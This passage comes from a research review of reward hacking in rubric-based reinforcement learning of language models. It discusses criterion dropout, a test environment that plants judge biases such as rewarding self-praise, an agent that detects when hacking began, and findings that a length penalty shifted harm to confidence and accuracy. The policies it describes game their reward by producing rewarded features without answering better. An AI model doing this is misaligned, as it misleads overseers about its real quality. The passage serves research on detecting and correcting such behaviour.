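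The gains in medicine may be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the other scored 23.1, no better than ordinary training. That gap is larger than any medical improvement in the table. The science results are more convincing because the gains are mostly larger and every policy improved at both dropout rates.

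Rubrics also often repeat a requirement in different words, so dropping one copy leaves another that rewards the same trick. The researchers therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, and report a further gain of 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from that same medical setting and compares only the second run of each method. In the first runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

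Yang and colleagues compare dropout to an ensemble because each selection of criteria acts as a slightly different reward. Like an ensemble of reward models, dropout cannot remove shared errors, and the selections can share the judge's errors because one judge grades them all.

### Finding the fault

Most of these repairs would work better if developers knew when hacking began. In ordinary training nobody knows this, so it is hard to tell whether a detector works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem by deliberately adding a known flaw to the reward. Its test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature, which may be certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers can see both judges' results, so they can tell when the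 policy starts earning the bonus without improving its answers.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of the four biases on two datasets. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature had often accompanied good answers at the beginning of training. Such features are harder to correct because a criterion against them may also penalise good answers. Training on health conversations raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when the judge rewarded self-praise.

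The researchers then built an agent that reads the training logs without seeing the ordinary judge's separate score. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a possible trick, measures how often the trick appears and narrows down when it began. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began differed from the reference starting points by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect hacking in three of the runs.

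All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure false alarms. Each run had one clearly defined, planted bias, whereas a real judge may have several that overlap. The agent can describe the hack in words but doesn't repair anything. That description is most of what a developer needs to write a rubric criterion. With a scalar reward model, the developer could use the same description only to decide what kind of comparisons to collect.

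### Does the policy just find another fault?

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection to fixing faults one at a time. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and a reward may favour several of them. If a developer removes the reward for one, training can push the policy harder towards the others.

They demonstrated this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a scalar reward model, with a length penalty that subtracted a fixed number of points for every 100 tokens. They used four random seeds for each penalty strength.

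| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the repair had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that the pressure moved to confidence in particular, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15. A strong penalty might also have made the policy drop reasoning or detail that it needed.

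Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. They construct four cases that look identical on the fixed set but lead to different outcomes after training, because the starting policies differ. Telling them apart requires the answers that the policy writes after training against the repaired reward. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success. They recommend training at least two different starting policies against the repaired reward, then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the answers as well as their accuracy.

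Their theory covers any reward that ends in a single number, including a rubric score, but their experiment did not use a rubric. With a separate verdict for each criterion, a developer could see some substitutions as they happened, such as a drop in the accuracy score after adding a criterion for shorter answers. A shift towards something the rubric doesn't mention, such as unwarranted confidence, would go unnoticed until somebody measured it.

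Methods that draw new criteria from current answers have an advantage here, because they examine what the policy writes after each repair. But they can miss a fault, depending on which answers they compare. If the policy becomes slightly more overconfident at every step, comparing its answers with those from the previous step will show little difference, while comparing them with the starting policy's answers would show the change. If every current answer to a prompt is overconfident, a criterion against overconfidence gives them all the same score and so provides no training signal for GRPO. Shao and colleagues' system would discard that criterion, even though it describes the fault correctly.
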